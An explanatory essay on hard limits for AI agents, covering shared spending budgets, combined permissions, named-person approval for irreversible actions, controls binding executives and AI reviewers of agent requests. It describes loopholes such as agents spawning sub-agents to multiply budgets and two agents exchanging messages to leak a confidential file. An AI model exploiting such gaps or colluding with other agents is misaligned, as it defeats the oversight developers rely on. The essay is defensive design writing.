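A developer can count how many people have access to a model's weights, how much an agent has spent and which websites it can reach. It can check these before an action, as an exchange trader's software can check the size of an order, and it doesn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe to do so. A trader may need days to sell a large position, whereas a developer can revoke an agent's network access in seconds, though it cannot recall stolen weights.

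Together, these limits still have to keep the developer within its overall limit. Suppose 200 agents may each spend $500 a day on computing, for a total of $100,000. If each agent can start ten more with the same allowance, the possible total rises to $1.1 million, although every agent is within its limit. The developer should give each task one budget that all its agents share. Permissions also have to be considered in combination. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but has no internet access, and another has internet access but cannot read the files. If they can exchange messages, they can leak a file together.

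A spending cap alone is a poor limit on harm, because submitting a false form or publishing a malicious program costs almost nothing. The developer also needs rules for actions that are hard to reverse, such as requiring a named person's approval before an agent publishes software or changes a monitor. An exception should state what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and the software should withdraw the permission automatically at that time.

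Limits need to apply to senior people too. For a company whose models can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff could not easily bypass. It also plans to collect records of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Banks had many such records before their worst losses, so an AI developer would also have to decide who must act on an alert and how soon.

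None of these limits controls what a model tells a user who has permission to ask. Restricting an agent's network access, for example, cannot stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, so developers would still need filters and capability thresholds.

Human approval can also become meaningless if there are too many requests. If agents make 10,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing one day's requests takes about 83 hours. The developer can block most risky actions and reserve human approval for a few. It can also have another AI model review the requests, but a reviewer built from the same model as the agents may share their mistakes. Testers should therefore try the reviewer on harmful actions that other safeguards have missed.
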